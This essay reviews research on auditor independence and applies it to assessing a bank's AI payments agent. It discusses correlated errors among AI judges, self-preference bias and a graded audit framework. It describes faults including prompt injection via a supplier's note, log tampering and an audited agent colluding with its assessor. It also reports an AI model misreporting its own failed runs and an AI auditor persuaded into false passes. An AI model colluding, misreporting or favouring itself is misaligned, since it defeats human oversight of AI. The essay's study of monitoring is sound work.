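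Other firms compete for that profit by bidding less than the first year's work will cost them, a practice known as low-balling. The winner needs the later years' fees to recover its loss, so a client that threatens to leave has some power over its auditor.

DeAngelo argued, however, that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to report faults. Suppose the firm has ten clients, each worth $60,000 a year, and one of them will leave if the firm reports a fault. Staying silent saves $60,000, but if the silence is discovered, the other nine clients leave and the firm loses $540,000. Silence is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 60,000 ÷ 540,000, or about 11%. DeAngelo called the profits from the other clients a "collateral bond", which the firm forfeits if someone catches it cheating.

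Now suppose the firm also earns $150,000 a year from consulting for the client that wants it to keep quiet. Silence then saves the firm $210,000 and is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 39%. This assumes that the client stays even after exposure. If it leaves with the rest, the threshold is 28%, or 10% without the consulting income. Fines and lawsuits, which the example leaves out, would lower the thresholds further.

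DeAngelo predicted that large audit firms would be more independent than small ones, since a firm with 100 equal clients has a threshold of only about 1%. If all ten clients in the example buy the same $150,000 of consulting, the threshold returns to 11%, because the firm has both more to gain from silence and more to lose from exposure. On this argument, the danger is that an assessor depends on one client, whether for assessment or consulting income. Arruñada (1999), in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, drew a similar conclusion and proposed that audit firms disclose how widely they spread their income across clients.

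Whether the bond influences the people who decide is less clear, since a partner can depend on one client even when the firm doesn't, as happened at Enron. The accountants' professional body in the US commissioned four economists and accounting scholars to defend joint auditing and consulting. In *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) argued that any threat to a firm's independence put all its audit revenue at risk, and that the six largest firms together earned more than $6 billion a year from audits. They also found that at most three of 610 legal claims against those firms alleged that other services had impaired independence. Five years later Andersen lost its whole business, so the penalty was as large as Antle and colleagues had argued, but it hadn't been enough to deter the firm.

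Some evidence points the other way. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) looked at how much each client mattered to the local office that audited it. Among financially troubled companies, auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions (warnings that a client may not survive the coming year) to their larger clients. Concern for reputation seems to have outweighed dependence on those clients.

Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, which the whole argument assumes. They found the link between a large bond and the chance of discovering a fault very vague. A firm with a lot to lose has a reason to try harder, but its staff may still not consider that an invoice could be forged.

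The bond also works only if the other clients want an honest auditor. Companies that need investors' trust probably do, but a software vendor that wants a badge for its website may not care. An assessor known to be lenient might even gain customers.

Caring about reputation can also backfire. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* models a manager and an auditor who deal with each other twice, and assumes that the auditor cares only about its reputation. A scheming manager can still draw the auditor into misreporting. Something similar could happen with the bank's agent. If an assessor approved the agent last year and now finds a fault that was there all along, reporting it would also reveal the earlier mistake.

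### What consulting teaches the auditor

Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, began a line of research on the possible benefits of selling both auditing and consulting. The central idea is knowledge spillover, in which what a firm learns in one job helps it do the other. Arruñada gives the example of a company's internal controls, since judging them takes largely the same information as improving them. Consulting work also lets a firm employ specialists it couldn't keep busy with audits alone.

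An assessor that also advises the bank could find enough extra faults to outweigh its loss of independence. Suppose an assessor that does no other work for the bank finds 60% of faults and reports 90% of those, or 54% of all faults. If the assessor that also advises the bank finds 80%, it can withhold almost a third of what it finds and still report the same share (80% × 67.5% = 54%). Whether consulting helps or harms depends on these rates of finding and reporting faults, which theory doesn't supply.

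Antle and colleagues, who supported joint services, thought the case for such savings was intuitively strong but admitted that no quantitative estimates existed. Arruñada, another supporter, conceded that spillovers about a particular client were becoming less important in large firms, because separate teams or even separate companies handled auditing and consulting. This is a problem for the argument for joint services, because firms often offer separate teams as a safeguard. If the teams share no information, the auditors gain nothing from the consulting work, but the firm still collects both fees.

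A firm that helped the bank choose its payment limits may notice faults elsewhere in the agent more quickly, but it is less likely to notice that the limits themselves are wrong, because it would be reviewing its own work. A single probability of finding a fault hides this difference.

In *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?*, Friedman and Mahieux add that consulting can change audits even if auditors stay unbiased and learn nothing from it. In their model, firms compete in the audit and consulting markets at once, and conditions in the consulting market affect how much they invest in audit quality. A ban on selling both services to the same client could therefore affect audits in ways largely unrelated to independence.

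### Shopping for a verdict

In the models so far, the client has one auditor and can only threaten to leave. A client can get a favorable result much more easily if it can try several assessors and publish the result it likes best. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) studies this problem in credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default. The companies that issue the investments pay for the ratings.

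In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency receives an imperfect private signal about which it is, then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes that rating. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, but others trust whatever rating they see. If the agency knowingly gave a bad investment a good rating and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

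No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. It inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected reputational cost. With a fee of $100,000, a 5% chance of getting caught and $1 million of future business at stake, the expected cost is $50,000, so the agency inflates the rating. The incentive to inflate is stronger when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rare, as in a boom, and when the issuer is more important to the agency, as in DeAngelo's problem of the valuable client.

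The model predicts a worse outcome with two truthful agencies than with one. Investors could compare two opinions if they saw both, but an issuer that gets one good rating and one bad rating can publish the good one and withhold the bad one. Two truthful agencies still produce a better outcome than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

Ratings shopping, in which a vendor gets several ratings and publishes the best one, can mislead people even when every assessor is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp assumed that every agency's rating is unbiased and still found that the published ratings were too high. Suppose an honest assessor has a 20% chance of passing a faulty agent. If the vendor hires three assessors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the agent is 49%. Ratings of simple assets tend to agree, so shopping gains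 little, but the incentive to shop grows with complexity. AI agents are complex, and assessors don't yet agree on how to test them, so the incentive is probably strong.

Bolton and colleagues considered three remedies. If the issuer pays before it sees the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still suppress a bad one. Compulsory publication of every rating prevents that. But an agency that has already collected its fee may do careless work, so someone must also check its methods. Upfront payment looks weaker outside the model, because an assessor paid in advance may still want next year's contract. Investors could also commission the ratings themselves. Skreta and Veldkamp found that this would reduce the bias but could leave nobody willing to pay for the information.

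Evidence from auditing supports the worry about competition. *Contagious Deregulation* studied a reform that removed an audit requirement for smaller grants. Auditors lost clients and then issued fewer negative reports on the larger grants that still needed audits. Further tests in the study suggest that auditors competed for the remaining clients by offering leniency.

### When the assessor uses the agent's own model

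A bank shopping for a favorable assessment of its agent is most likely to succeed when assessors make different mistakes. Those differences also help find faults, provided the bank can't hide the reports it dislikes. This matters because assessors increasingly use AI models to test agents, and an assessor may use the same model that runs the agent.

The danger can be written as a formula. Let pA be the chance that the agent misses a fault, such as a forged invoice, and pB the chance that the assessor's model misses it. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same things (assuming they miss equally often). Then:

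chance that both miss = pA × pB + ρ × √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

Suppose an agent and its assessor each miss 10% of forged invoices. If their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of forgeries get past both, and the assessor catches nine out of ten that the agent missed. With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% get past both, and the assessor catches only about half of those the agent missed. With a correlation of 1, 10% get past both, and the assessor catches none that the agent missed.

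Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might hope. If n reviewers have the same correlation ρ between each pair, they are worth this many independent reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

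Errors may be more correlated on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At the average of 0.77, the formula makes three forecasters worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike when models shared a developer or base architecture, and when the models were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These studies mostly used models that are now well behind the best, so if the trend has continued, the errors of today's models may be even more alike. None of the studies tested how well one agent audits another.

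### Grading an assessor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers both shared technology and the older concern about who pays for the audit. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the assessor, how much technology the assessor shares with the agent, and how easily someone could have altered the records.

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | Shared technology | Records |
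|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the agent can't alter but its operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the deployer pays | A different vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
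| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the assessor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code produced them |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest score. A regulator's auditor that runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events gets 0, however strong its legal powers. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that defeating just one of the three protections is enough to get an undeserved pass, which an average would hide. In their calculations, the average overrated an audit in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of scores, compared with 27% for the lowest score.

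They applied the model to an agent that checks invoices, much like the bank's, and considered four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising an alarm.
- A duplicate invoice carries altered payment details.
- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
- The agent under audit and the assessor's agent secretly cooperate to hide a finding.

The chance that an assessor catches and reports a fault the agent missed is the chance that the assessor's technology catches it, multiplied by the chance that the assessor then reports it. This is zero if the fault can't be detected from the records. The worst case is the fault that the audit is least likely to catch and report, which an attacker would presumably choose.

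| Audit | Overall grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, hardware-backed records | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, hardware-backed records | 2 | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different technology, hardware-backed records | 3 | 85.9% |
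| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different technology, ordinary logs | 1 | 0% |

The internal team with different technology catches and reports 51.6% of the faults that the agent missed, compared with 8.9% for the outside firm with the same model. The outside firm reports 90% of what it catches and the internal team only 60%, but the outside firm catches just 9.9% of these faults, while the internal team catches 85.9%. The internal team's better records don't explain the gap, because none of these four faults needs the highest grade of record.

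Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed all these inputs rather than measuring them, and chose the reporting rates themselves. They assumed that 90% of an assessor's misses share a cause with the agent's when both use the same model, and that 5% do at the top technology grade. For different vendors they used 46%, which they derived from Kohli's panel, where the models were judging sentences rather than auditing agents. They warn against treating the percentages as expected detection rates for any real system.

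The internal team's advantage from using different technology holds under quite large changes in the assumptions. The team uses several vendors' models plus fixed rules that check each invoice mechanically. If the rules help only with the faults they directly check, the team's worst case falls from 51.6% to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's 8.9%. If only 80% of the outside firm's misses have a common cause, its figure rises to about 18%. The comparison can reverse, however, if managers suppress the internal team's findings. On the original figures, the team would do worse than the outside firm if it reported less than about 10% of what it caught, or about 17% on the stricter assumption. Such pressure is plausible, since Enron succeeded in getting Carl Bass removed.

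The zeros for ordinary logs follow from the assumption that an auditor can't find certain faults if someone may have rewritten the record, so they don't depend on any of the percentages. The ranking of the audits is less secure. It held in every test that kept the assumed differences between the technology grades, but not when Ghanem and Al-Bander halved those differences.

The original model's claim about large panels also needed qualification. In that model, some faults fool every reviewer that shares the agent's technology, so adding reviewers eventually stops helping. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that correlations between pairs of reviewers can't show how many such faults exist. The correlations could instead arise because some faults are harder to catch than others. For nine reviewers from different vendors, the original model predicts that 4.6% of all faults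 escape, while a model based on difficulty fits the same correlation and predicts only 0.9%. Reviewers who share nothing can still miss the same hard cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

The overall grade can also mislead. Two of the audits in the table have a grade of 1, but their worst cases are 0% and 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. The model also doesn't penalize false alarms, so more auditing always looks better.

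More importantly for the bank, the model leaves out anything human auditors find on their own. The 8.9% figure applies only to an outside firm that relies entirely on an AI reviewer from the agent's own model family. A tester who writes a forged email could do much better. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the assumptions with measurements, by planting known faults in agents and having assessors at each technology grade look for them.

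## Experiments on biased judgement, in people and in AI models

Economic models such as DeAngelo's assume that an auditor who keeps quiet about a fault knows the fault is there. If so, the remedy is to reward honesty more. Psychologists have tested whether people who work for one side instead come to believe what suits that side, and keep believing it even when they would earn more by being accurate.

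### Auditors and agents in the laboratory

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on conflicts of interest and biased judgement. The first used 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, which had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts were acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it.

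The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.037). When the auditors gave their own figures for the same items, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

This is a small effect, produced by very weak pressure. There was no real client, no fee depended on the answers, and nobody had to justify them. The auditors were also alert to the risk of bias, because Andersen had just collapsed and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Neither years of experience nor working out the right treatment before seeing the company's version made a difference. One might otherwise have suggested the latter as a safeguard for anyone assessing an AI agent.

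In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues paid people to be accurate. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent (here a human adviser) for each. The buyer and seller were negotiating over a fictional company, and the agents first advised their own side on its value. Each agent then wrote down an estimate of the company's true value, which only the experimenter saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. This gave any agent who had been exaggerating only for the client's benefit a reason to stop.

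The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both groups had read the same documents. The gap was about 1.2 standard deviations.

The agents worked under three different pay schemes. Some got a flat $9, some got a share of their client's gain, and some could receive up to $10 of "future business" at the client's discretion. The private valuations were biased under all three, with no significant difference between them. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for someone mattered more than the money did. I am wary of the conclusion about money, because there were only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, and the sums were tiny. Money could have had a real effect that the experiment was too small to find.

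The third experiment, which also had 112 participants, provides similarly thin evidence on the second half of that conclusion. Every agent got a flat $9, but some knew their clients better than others. Some never met them, some sat beside them exchanging paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference too could have been due to chance.

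The agents knew they were biased but greatly underestimated by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Agents hoping for more work endorsed their client's figure unchanged only 17% of the time, while about half of the other agents did. Two-thirds of the changes suggested by those hoping for more work made the client's position more extreme, so an assessor who wants next year's contract may go further than the client asked.

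These experiments fit some conflicts better than others. The agents in them openly took a side and then had to be impartial about the same question, which is closer to Andersen advising on the Raptors and then auditing them than to a firm that only audits. They were also judging the value of a company, which is a matter of opinion. A tester has little room for self-deception about whether the bank's payments agent failed, because the agent either paid the forged invoice or didn't. The tester has far more room when deciding whether the failure is "minor", which is the rating the head of payments cares about.

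In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual version of this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become. If they are right, asking an assessor to sign a statement of objectivity achieves little, because an honest but biased assessor will sign it.

### Telling people about the conflict

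Disclosure is the least demanding remedy. The assessor keeps the conflict but has to reveal it, so readers can discount the report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with jars of coins. One person saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, after hearing a figure from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the people advised by the second group learned how their adviser was paid.

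Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to push the guess up suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about that incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. According to Cain and colleagues, the advisers inflated their figures because they expected guessers to discount them, and because they felt that disclosing the incentive entitled them to exaggerate.

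Later work mostly supports the mechanism but narrows the claim. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the two explanations separately and found that disclosure backfires when recipients don't discount the advice enough. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side partly corrects this. Sunita Sah and colleagues reported in 2013 that disclosure can reduce trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, presumably because turning the advice down looks like an accusation.

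In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had a reputation to protect. Compulsory disclosure could still make the problem worse. They suggest that disclosure may also be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But competition helps only if the client wants the truth, and a vendor shopping for a certificate doesn't.

Some laboratory studies have found that disclosing conflicts of interest works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these studies made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm from biased advice, but a doctor or auditor may sincerely believe that advice, leaving no obvious lie to spot. The coin-jar experiments are also limited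 because they involved strangers, small sums and advisers who had no professional licence at risk.

Even a reader who takes the warning seriously can't tell how to correct for it. If a certificate states that the vendor paid for the assessment, the bank learns that the result may be too favourable but not by how much, and a pass has no score to lower.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing the incentive itself comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors, as companies under financial audit do. For two years Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a field experiment on 473 plants. A random half, roughly, came under new rules:

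- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by those repeat measurements.

The other plants carried on as before, and their auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did.

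Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules and kept understating pollution at the others, so they clearly knew how to measure it. Their understatement was almost purely self-interested, unlike the bias in the laboratory, which persisted even when people were paid to be accurate. The task probably explains much of the difference. Auditors read pollution levels from an instrument, and one who writes down a lower number is unlikely to believe it.

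The experiment cannot show which of the new rules produced the result, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. In DeAngelo's terms, random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor gained from silence, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one, and repeat measurement raised the chance that a false reading would be exposed. Either effect might have been enough alone. The bonus for accuracy makes the effects even harder to separate in the second year.

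The higher fee may also explain some of the improvement. Auditors received more than plants usually paid, so they may have been able to afford to measure properly. A regulator that copied the random assignment but kept the old fee might get much less improvement, which matters when estimating what such a system would cost. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed more groups of plants, such as one with repeat measurement and another with central payment.

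Repeat measurement is also harder to apply to AI agents than random assignment is. A second team can measure a chimney again within weeks and expect a similar figure. To repeat a test of the bank's payments agent, a second team would need the same model version, tools and permissions, and a list of what the first team tried.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Nobody can read the full record of an agent handling 10,000 invoices, so assessors increasingly ask an AI model, known as a judge, to grade it. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues established the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and examined whether judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 appeared to raise its own win rate by about 10%, and an early version of Claude appeared to raise its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not appear to favour itself, and the researchers said they had too little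 data to be sure. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could often recognise their own writing, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured itself.

Those models are long obsolete, but self-preference is still difficult to measure. Suppose a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's 70% of the time. That could be bias, or its answers could be better 70% of the time. If careful human graders who don't know who wrote each answer prefer the judge's answers 60% of the time, only the ten-point difference needs explaining.

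Some of those ten points may not be favouritism either. A model that gets a maths problem wrong will often miss the mistake when it grades its own answer, but it might have missed the same mistake in another model's answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often a judge wrongly votes for its own answer with how often it wrongly votes for one by a model of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average, and five of the 11 models tested ended at or below zero. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a strong preference remained, and it fell below statistical significance for only four of the 11 models.

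A judge may pass a faulty agent because it can't detect the fault, or out of something like loyalty. The damage to someone relying on the audit is the same either way, but the remedies differ because a more capable judge should help with the first problem and might not help with the second.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank a panel of outside judges gives it. Both rank the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Seven of the eight still favoured themselves without a marking scheme, so the scheme's wording was not the cause. Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their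 own family about as much as their own, which suggests that an assessor gains little by switching to another model from the same family as the agent's.

Other results from 2026 are less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) scored 20 models on a scale where zero means no bias. Eight favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down, and three were too close to zero to tell. The scores ran from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images. All of them favoured themselves, though GPT-4o only slightly. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) gave models different characters and had them judge stories. The models favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly.

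The size of the bias, and even its direction, depends on the model, the task and the method of measurement. An assessor therefore can't apply a standard correction to a judge's scores. The assessor would have to check its own judge against careful human grading on the same kind of work.

Real office work is a less tidy but more relevant test than exam questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. These were among the best models available, so self-preference is not limited to the small, old models used in much of the academic literature. Epoch's staff set the standard and graded the work by hand, so they faced a self-review threat of their own when they judged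 their colleagues' work to be better than a machine's. But the faults they describe are concrete enough that this probably doesn't explain the result.

One of those faults occurred in an earlier round of the same project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though it had nothing to gain from the error. This is very close to the mistake of the bank's engineers, whose tests shared the agent's assumptions.

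### Panels of AI judges

Taking a vote among several judges does less to correct for an unreliable one when the judges share errors. Kohli's panel of nine models, described earlier, was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and varied how randomly the models answered, but the figure hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

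Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A bank that assumed the judges were independent would therefore put far too much trust in a unanimous pass.

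Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges on the same questions, so people seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. But the comparison favors people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, and a misconception shared by most people therefore counted as correct. The estimate also treated people as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for groups with the same training or employer.

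In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise in September with newer models. The judges chose the better of two answers where the right choice was already known. The table shows their results on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel in the study by Hossain and colleagues | Average correlation between errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
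|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of the stronger models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six stronger models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies, but together they are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Each is right more than 90% of the time, but their errors are correlated. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Hossain and colleagues don't know what causes the correlation. It barely changed when they adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by how the small models did, which suggests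 that it doesn't arise simply because good models fail only on the hardest questions.

The table also shows why independence can't be the only goal. Inaccurate judges often make different errors from the others, but that is a poor reason to include them. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to and made the majority slightly more accurate, but the three best models alone did better still.

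Shared errors also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten judges compare two agents on 100 tasks. Someone who treats the result as 1,000 separate votes will be too confident, because the ten votes on each task largely repeat one another. When Hossain and colleagues counted votes this way, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each task once.

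Panels can still improve on a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, found that a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but still outperformed every one of its members. Errors were more alike within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. In Kohli's panel, model family made hardly any difference. An assessor therefore can't tell how independent its judges are just from knowing which models they are, and has to measure their independence on cases with known answers.

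### What a different paymaster can change

The auditors in Gujarat knew the true readings, or could easily have got them, but the old system gave them a reason to report false ones. Changing who chose and paid them, and checking their work, led them to report more truthfully. These changes would not fix a blind spot that a model shares with the agent it is judging, because the model misses the problem too. If the agent pays a forged invoice because the email looks routine, and the judge passes the payment for the same reason, a regulator that appoints the assessor and pays it from a central fund will receive the same clean report that the bank would have received.

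People have blind spots as well as bad incentives, and the agents who valued the fictional company stayed biased even on a flat fee. Models can also notice a fault and then fail to report it. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 test cases in which one AI model made a decision without quite enough evidence and another audited it. The auditor often saw the gap at once. The first model then had a chance to explain itself, and in 12% of cases the auditor changed its verdict to compliant although it had received no new evidence. In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never wrongly passed the decision.

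This was a small experiment published on a blog, with only 25 cases in the comparison group, so the contrast is suggestive at best. It still resembles the reporting problem that economists worry about in human auditors, except that persuasion rather than a fee sways the auditor. A reminder to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations as evidence cut the rate from 12% to 4%. The reminder is cheaper than anything tried in Gujarat, but it worked only because the auditor had already detected the gap, and it would not help a judge that had missed it.

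The people who run the judge can still have a financial interest in its verdict. The bank, or a firm that wants its business, can shop for a lenient model as issuers shop for ratings, so the result can be biased even if the model has no motive of its own. Paying the assessor from a central pool would remove much of the reason to do this. Catching the forged invoice would still require a judge that doesn't make the agent's mistake, or a person who can check by email.

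## Cases and studies of firms that assessed themselves

Almost all research on auditing concerns outside auditors who also have other business with the client. A company that tests its own agent has no such auditor, so evidence on self-assessment has to come from other fields. The best evidence comes from banking, where many large banks have used their own risk estimates since 2007 to calculate the capital they must hold. The best-known failure of self-assessment is Boeing's 737 MAX.

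### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum, which under the older rules was €8 for every €100 a bank lent without collateral to a company, however safe the company was. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II let banks calculate the minimum with their own statistical models instead. The most important figure in these models is the borrower's probability of default within the next year. A bank that estimates a lower probability needs less capital.

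This was only partly self-assessment, because supervisors had to approve each model. But the bank built the model, supplied its inputs and benefited from a low estimate, so there was both a self-review threat and a self-interest threat.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German banks' use of their own models of default risk to set their capital requirements. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the models, but those 45 held about half the loans. Each bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. While a portfolio was waiting, the bank still reported a default probability for each borrower, but the figure did not affect its capital requirement. The paper could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when only one of the estimates affected a capital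 requirement.

The estimates used to set required capital were 22% to 29% lower. Correcting this would raise the required capital for a loan with the median default probability from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100.

Banks also underestimated defaults on loans under the new system. From 2008 to 2012, they estimated an average default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. Their estimates for loans not yet under the new system were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The banks' own staff produced both sets of estimates, so an unnoticed flaw in their methods should have affected both. Self-interest explains the difference better. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company, which suggests they knew about the risk.

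The table divides the loans under the new system into four equal groups, according to the risk the bank reported.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 unsecured, using reported risk | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
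| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

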